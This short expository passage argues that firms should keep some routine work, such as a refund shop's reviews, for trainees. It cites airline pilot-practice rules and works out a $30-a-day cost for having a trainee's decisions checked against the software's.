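If a rule required every firm to train some beginners, none would gain by leaving the training to competitors. Airlines already work under such a rule, which makes them all give their pilots certain kinds of practice. A firm can also act alone by keeping some ordinary work for people. At $1.50 per review, giving a trainee 20 of the refund shop's 400 daily refunds would cost about $30 a day, or somewhat more while she is slow. The shop could compare her decisions with the software's and have an experienced clerk check the cases where they differ. The clerk would find some mistakes by the trainee and some software errors that nobody had noticed.
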